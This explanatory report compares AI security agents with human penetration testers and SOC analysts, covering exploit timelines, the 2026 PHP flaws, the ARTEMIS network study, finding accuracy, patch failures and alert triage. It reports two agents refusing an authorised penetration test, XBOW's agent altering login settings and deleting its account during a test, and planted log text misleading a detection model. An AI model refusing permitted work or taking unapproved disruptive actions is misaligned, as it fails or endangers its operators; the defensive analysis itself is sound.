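Other measurements do show a large drop, though much of it came before AI could have caused it. For 2018 and 2019, Google's security firm Mandiant put the mean delay between a patch and the first known attack at 63 days, but by 2023 its estimate was down to 5. Its estimate for 2025 is minus 7 days, meaning that the attack came before the patch on average. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* also says that the time from disclosure to attack fell from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. These figures needn't match CISA's, because they come from attacks that Google and Mandiant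 observed, while CISA lists a flaw only after it has reliable evidence of an attack.

Attackers may also have little need for speed. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon finding that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. An attacker with that many old flaws to choose from can succeed without writing a new exploit the day a patch appears. In that case, finding flaws and writing patches faster would protect fewer people than installing patches faster.

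### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web (2026), in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, reported that an estimated 70% of websites use the language and that researchers had found the flaws during audits with OpenAI and Google models. Three parties had already reported one of the flaws, so it was hard to keep secret.

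News of the flaw leaked during the embargo, the agreed period of secrecy before disclosure. Lbath and colleagues note that attempts to exploit the flaw also began before the embargo ended. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). This could protect their own servers, but they depended on PHP's developers for the repair. The developers, in turn, had no way to install the repair they published on millions of other people's servers.

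By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Site owners may have patched or limited access in time, or few attackers may have had a reliable exploit. Five days of reports are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and a quiet break-in might take much longer to notice.

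## How automated loops compare with human red and blue teams

In 2016 the automated hacking system Mayhem competed against 14 human teams at DEF CON and finished last. This was a direct comparison, since people and machines did the same work on the same programs. Most later comparisons are weaker because they either compare human and AI results on different tasks or report the opinions of people who have seen both at work. For modern AI agents, the best direct evidence is about attack. Comparisons of repair and detection rely mainly on results from different tasks.

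### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS on one network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten security professionals and AI agents look for vulnerabilities in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They paid each professional $2,000 and asked them to work for at least 10 hours.

The researchers built one of these agents, ARTEMIS. A supervising model gives jobs to other models, up to eight at a time in these runs, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS reports it. One version used only GPT-5, and the other combined several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 hours counted.

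Each vulnerability earned points for its severity and for how hard it was to find and exploit. The numbers of valid reports in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Rank | Participant | Reports | Valid | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 85.8 |
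| 5 | Professional | 7 | 7 | 68.4 |
| 6 | Professional | 7 | 7 | 65.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 8 to 10 | Three professionals | 16 | 15 | 39.0 to 53.0 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 12 and 13 | Two professionals | 7 | 6 | 25.4 and 26.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled early. ARTEMIS used some of the same models without any refusals, so the software around a model made a large difference.

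ARTEMIS's second place depends partly on the scoring formula, and its lead was small. The formula does not deduct points for false reports, and ARTEMIS made two. Ranked by the number of valid findings, it would have come third. It beat the next professional by 5.2 points, and a single high-severity flaw earns 5 points for severity alone. Lin and colleagues say they had too few participants for meaningful statistical tests. The winner also had an advantage because they had studied the network's public side at length before the official start.

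The professionals were much more accurate. Of their 71 reports, 69 were valid (97%), compared with 15 of 22 (68%) for the two versions of ARTEMIS. In one false report, ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in with a default password because the server had returned a success code. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person would have seen on the screen.

ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw through a web page for controlling Windows machines remotely. ARTEMIS reported minor problems with the same page and moved on. But working from a command line also helped it. Modern browsers refused to open the management page of one old server, so the professionals gave up on it, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in.

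Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each one at least once. They conclude that ARTEMIS has more difficulty recognising where a flaw might be than exploiting it.

These results come from 2025 models, which are now well behind the newest ones. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step attacks. A newer model would probably do better on the university network too, but the simulations don't show how it would rank against professionals.

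The 10-hour limit may have hurt the professionals, since most penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system, last one to two weeks. The best of them tended to use one break-in to get deeper into the network, while ARTEMIS usually reported a flaw and moved on.

### How many AI findings are real

Other figures for the precision of AI findings (the share of reports that are valid) come from separate measurements. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the results of the company's 2025 reports to HackerOne. In *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, Carettoni and Trummer of the security firm Doyensec checked every finding that two commercial products, Aikido and XBOW, made in two open-source web applications in 2026. Aikido sponsored the study. Anthropic's figure covers flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical.

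| Finder | Who judged the reports | Valid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XBOW on HackerOne, 2025 | The companies that received them | 641 of 886 (72%) |
| Aikido, 2026 | Doyensec | 49 of 51 (96%) |
| XBOW, 2026 | Doyensec | 31 of 32 (97%) |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Mostly outside security firms | 1,587 of 1,752 (90.6%) |
| The ten professionals, 2025 | Lin and colleagues, with the university's IT staff | 69 of 71 (97%) |

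Different counting rules could explain almost all of XBOW's apparent improvement from 72% to 97%. On HackerOne, companies closed 209 of its reports as "informative", often because their policies excluded that type of flaw, and these count as failures in the 72% figure. Carettoni and Trummer accepted any real flaw as valid, even one with no practical impact. If all 209 reports would have met that standard, XBOW's 2025 figure would be 850 of 886, or 96%.

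The 72% also includes 208 duplicates, which described real flaws that someone else had already reported. Without them, only 433 of the 886 closed reports (49%) gave a company a valid, new finding.

The 2025 result also had human help, since XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submitting them. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW's AI work, gives much of the credit to checks that do not use a language model, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. To confirm one common type of web flaw, for example, XBOW opens the page in a real browser and checks whether the injected code runs.

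XBOW reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard, and its developer reports that it reached first place worldwide that August (XBOW, 2025). The leaderboard ranks it against thousands of human bug hunters working separately, who choose their own targets and hours. XBOW can scan thousands of applications at once, so its rank reflects volume as well as skill. That volume is valuable to a company that wants many sites tested, but the rank does not show that XBOW would beat a good human tester on any one site.

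Mythos Preview's findings had a validity rate of 90.6%, but the reviewers agreed that a finding was high or critical in only 62.4% of cases. Garrity doubts the validity figure because in September Anthropic's public ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. But the withdrawn findings were 9% of the ledger's 2,736 entries, which is about what one would expect from a 91% validity rate if all the withdrawn findings were false. The stronger reason for doubt is that maintainers had not yet settled 2,096 of the entries.

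Anthropic reports that Cloudflare's team considers Mythos Preview's false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic gives neither rate.

### The flaws that nobody reported

Precision does not account for the flaws a tester missed. That requires recall, the share of existing flaws that the tester found, which nobody can calculate for real software without knowing every flaw. Carettoni and Trummer left recall out because even a long manual review might not have found every flaw.

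Comparing several testers does give an upper limit. Aikido reports that its product and XBOW's had only three findings in common. Together they therefore found about 77 flaws:

49 + 31 − 3 = 77

Aikido missed at least 28 of these and XBOW at least 46, so their recall was at most 64% and 40% respectively, although both had precision of at least 96%. The count is approximate because two of XBOW's findings had the same root cause.

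Human testers also miss a lot. The ten professionals in the university study found 49 different vulnerabilities between them, and none found more than 13, or about 27% of the total. This is understandable, since they had about 10 hours to test 8,000 machines, but it means that a clean report from one skilled tester isn't strong evidence that a network is secure either.

Human and AI testers are useful together because they have different blind spots. A university that used both would have learned about the problems with the old server that only ARTEMIS broke into and the remote-control page that ARTEMIS misjudged.

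### Setting AI patches beside the human record

The usual human benchmark for repair is Li and Paxson's 2017 study, in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. This figure and the AI results from earlier sections come from separate measurements and are poorly suited to comparison.

| Patches | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human security fixes | Part of the flaw remains | About 7% |
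| Team Atlanta's patches in the AI Cyber Challenge | The patch fails the contest's checks | 16% |
| Simple agents' patches that passed every automatic check | Experts reject the patch | 38% and 46% |
| AI patches for 1Password's six difficult flaws | The flaw remains, or the patch adds a new one | 53.9% |
| AI patches in OpenAI's Defense Factory | Engineers roll back the fix | 0.53% |

The results range from AI performing more than ten times better than people to more than seven times worse, because each row measures something different.

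The patches had reached different stages. Human developers had already revised and adopted the fixes in Li and Paxson's study, while 1Password graded patches that no person had reviewed. Suppose that 25% of developers' first drafts are wrong, and that reviewers catch three-quarters of the bad drafts while accepting every good one. Out of 100 drafts, the project would adopt 75 good fixes and about 6 bad ones:

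6.25 ÷ 81.25 ≈ 7.7%

Developers could therefore have a failure rate close to the study's even if a quarter of their first attempts were wrong. A fair comparison would use AI and human patches from the same stage, either before review or after it.

The definitions of failure differ too. The 7% excludes fixes that removed the flaw but broke a feature, while rollbacks mostly capture those. 1Password's flaws were also unusually hard, whereas the human record covers a broad range of fixes.

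A direct comparison would give professional developers and agents the same flaws, time and tests, then have experts grade the patches without knowing who wrote them. A 2015 study comparing GenProg with student programmers came fairly close to this design, but students are a poor substitute for maintainers of a large project, as is GenProg for a modern model.

### Deciding which alerts matter

Blue teams spend much of their time triaging alerts, deciding whether to close each one or pass it on for fuller investigation. Closing an alert about a real attack is a more serious mistake than passing on a false alarm, because the team may never look at the attack again.

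*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of running a language model agent on this task. The test used 1,247 alerts from a replay of four days of recorded network activity. The recording included a multi-stage attack, which caused 225 of those alerts. The agents could search the surrounding logs before deciding. Every approach missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

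Many of these errors occurred when an agent searched for related activity, found nothing and closed the alert as harmless, although it might have searched in the wrong place. One approach closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when they returned at least one record. Having an agent review its own decision did not help. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

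These results do not show a limit on what AI can do. Tsegai and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and then reduced the misses to 3.1% with the same model in a design called AIDA. One agent investigates and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third decides. AIDA also requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on.

In a smaller test, the investigating agent caught 93% of attack alerts without the other two agents, so better evidence gathering probably accounts for most of the gain. The researchers had adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario, which may have given it an advantage over the standard approaches. But AIDA missed only one of 20 attack alerts in a second scenario.

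Nearly all the attack alerts in the main test came from two kinds of scanning, which is an early and noisy part of an attack. Only two alerts came from the attacker gaining higher privileges, and AIDA missed one of them.

Attack alerts are also much rarer in real work than in this test, where they made up 18% of the total. AIDA wrongly passed on 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or about 1.2%. Suppose that a company receives 20,000 alerts a day, of which 20 come from attacks:

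attack alerts passed on = 20 × 0.969 ≈ 19

harmless alerts passed on = 19,980 × 0.0117 ≈ 235

About one in 13 of the alerts reaching an analyst would be real, compared with 95% in the test. The analyst would still have far less to read, with 254 alerts instead of 20,000.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested an AI layer that removed about 90% of false alerts but also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack. One attack often sets off several alerts, so the share of attacks missed can be lower than the share of alerts missed. In this case the extra alerts provided little protection, and 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the system had detected disappeared completely from the analysts' queue.

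A production system from Microsoft investigates incidents that other tools have already flagged and looks for parts of the attack that they missed. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) reports that customers judged 871 of 1,088 graded alerts to be correct over 120 days, a precision of 80.1%. The grades came from only 208 of the tens of thousands of organisations that have the system, and customers may be more likely to grade some kinds of alert than others.

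To estimate what the system misses, Freitas and Gharib hid known alerts from ten complex incidents and checked whether it could recover the activity from the remaining data. With GPT-5.4, a newer model than the one in the customer trial, it recovered about two-thirds.

None of these studies had human analysts work through the same alerts, so they cannot show whether people would have done better. Microsoft's internal data show that human attention is scarce. Some organisations see up to 232 incidents a day, and 51% are never resolved. An agent that misses 40% of attacks would be an improvement for alerts nobody was going to read, but it would be dangerous if it closed alerts an analyst would otherwise have investigated.

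### What human exercises test besides software

The university contest left out much of what a human red team does. The rules prohibited phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The study therefore measured how well people and agents find weaknesses, but not whether the university would have noticed an intruder.

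Human exercises often try to answer that second question. CISA's test did, and it exposed poor communication between system administrators and the security operations centre. An exercise can also reveal that nobody knows who may shut down an important server at night, or that managers argue for hours about whether to tell customers.

Deception and physical entry are also gaps in automated loops. A human red team may phone the help desk to ask for a password reset, or follow an employee through a locked door. Lbath and colleagues left social engineering (deceiving people to gain access) out of their ratings because it has no comparable check of correctness. The same problem makes it hard to include in a loop. A program can rerun a proof-of-concept attack against a patched image reader in seconds, but testing whether training made a receptionist more suspicious requires a new trick and probably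 takes several months.

Human testers may also know more about the business. Carettoni and Trummer changed the severity of 25 of the 80 valid findings from Aikido and XBOW, lowering 23 of them, often because the tools had overestimated the harm. For example, Aikido rated a leak of picture titles, file paths and ID numbers as high severity, though they gave an attacker no further access. An outside consultant can make the same mistake, but can also ask the client what the data are for.

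People who expect agents to take on more of this work have some good arguments. Lin and colleagues expect progress in agents that use graphical interfaces to remove many of ARTEMIS's weaknesses. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving triage agents information about staff roles, planned maintenance and the purpose of each machine, which would supply some of the missing context. Cloudflare's agents already use the company's internal documents for context.

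Agents can also help defend against deception, not just attacks on code. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is a single example from the model's developer.

The OpenAI agents that attacked outside companies in July 2026 operated over days to weeks, according to Lbath and colleagues, so agents can clearly run a long technical campaign against real organisations. A planned exercise could use such agents for the attack and still test how the staff respond. People would still need to handle physical entry and decide how far the exercise may go in deceiving employees.

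### Cost, speed and frequency

Lin and colleagues compare a professional at $60 an hour with the version of ARTEMIS that cost $18 an hour and came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the professional.

Neither price includes supervision. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, while someone from the IT department monitored the network. If the researcher's time also cost $60 an hour, the cheaper version of ARTEMIS would cost $78 an hour, more than hiring the professional. The saving depends on leaving agents unattended or having one person watch many of them.

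Commercial web tests also require human work that their price doesn't include. Aikido and XBOW each charged $4,000 per application, and a Doyensec researcher then needed about seven hours to check XBOW's findings in one application. Preparing reports for the maintainers of both applications took another two working days.

AI costs so little per alert that price may hardly matter. AIDA took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11 per alert. Microsoft's more thorough investigations took a median of 28 minutes and cost $2.04 in model use, excluding computing and storage. At $60 an hour, $2.04 pays for two minutes of a person's time. The AI Cyber Challenge teams spent $1,600 to $3,300 per accurate patch, but there is no matching figure for human repair.

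Aikido finished each application in under nine hours. XBOW took two days for one and six for the other, including several interruptions, and its report on the second arrived five days after the test ended. Both tools were faster than a typical human test, which takes one to two weeks, though a human test may cover more.

As with the older attack-simulation products, frequent testing may be the larger benefit. Aikido's price includes unlimited retests for 90 days, so a company could have every repair checked as soon as it is ready. XBOW's price includes one retest within 30 days. But the same agent may miss the same flaw each time, so a yearly human test could still find something that hundreds of automated tests had missed.

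### Who answers for a mistake

An authorised test can do damage whether a person or an AI agent runs it. During Doyensec's trial, XBOW's agent changed an application's login settings and locked itself out, then deleted its own test account. The server stopped responding twice, probably because it had run out of resources, and the test triggered more than 4,800 emails. Carettoni and Trummer had left the rate limits at their default settings and were using a test server, so the consequences were minor. On a live service, customers could have been locked out too.

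A human tester can make the same mistakes, but the client can ask that person what happened and why. When an agent makes them, responsibility is shared by the vendor, the company that chose the settings and whoever approved the test. HackerOne programmes hold the account owner responsible, and one removed XBOW for breaking a rule against automatic scanners.

Good records make it easier to trace an error. AIDA permanently logs the evidence, the challenge and the reason for each decision, so an analyst can see why it closed an alert. When one of XBOW's reports gave inconsistent totals for its findings, Carettoni and Trummer had too little information to tell whether software had miscounted or somebody had added findings by hand.

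Detection agents are also vulnerable because they read logs that an attacker can partly write. Lbath and colleagues cite a test in which text planted in a log misled a model. Tsegai and colleagues recommend human review for high-impact decisions. This makes someone clearly responsible, but the reviewer sees only the alerts that the agent passes on. Unless the team also samples the alerts the agent closes, nobody will be able to notice the attacks it dismissed.
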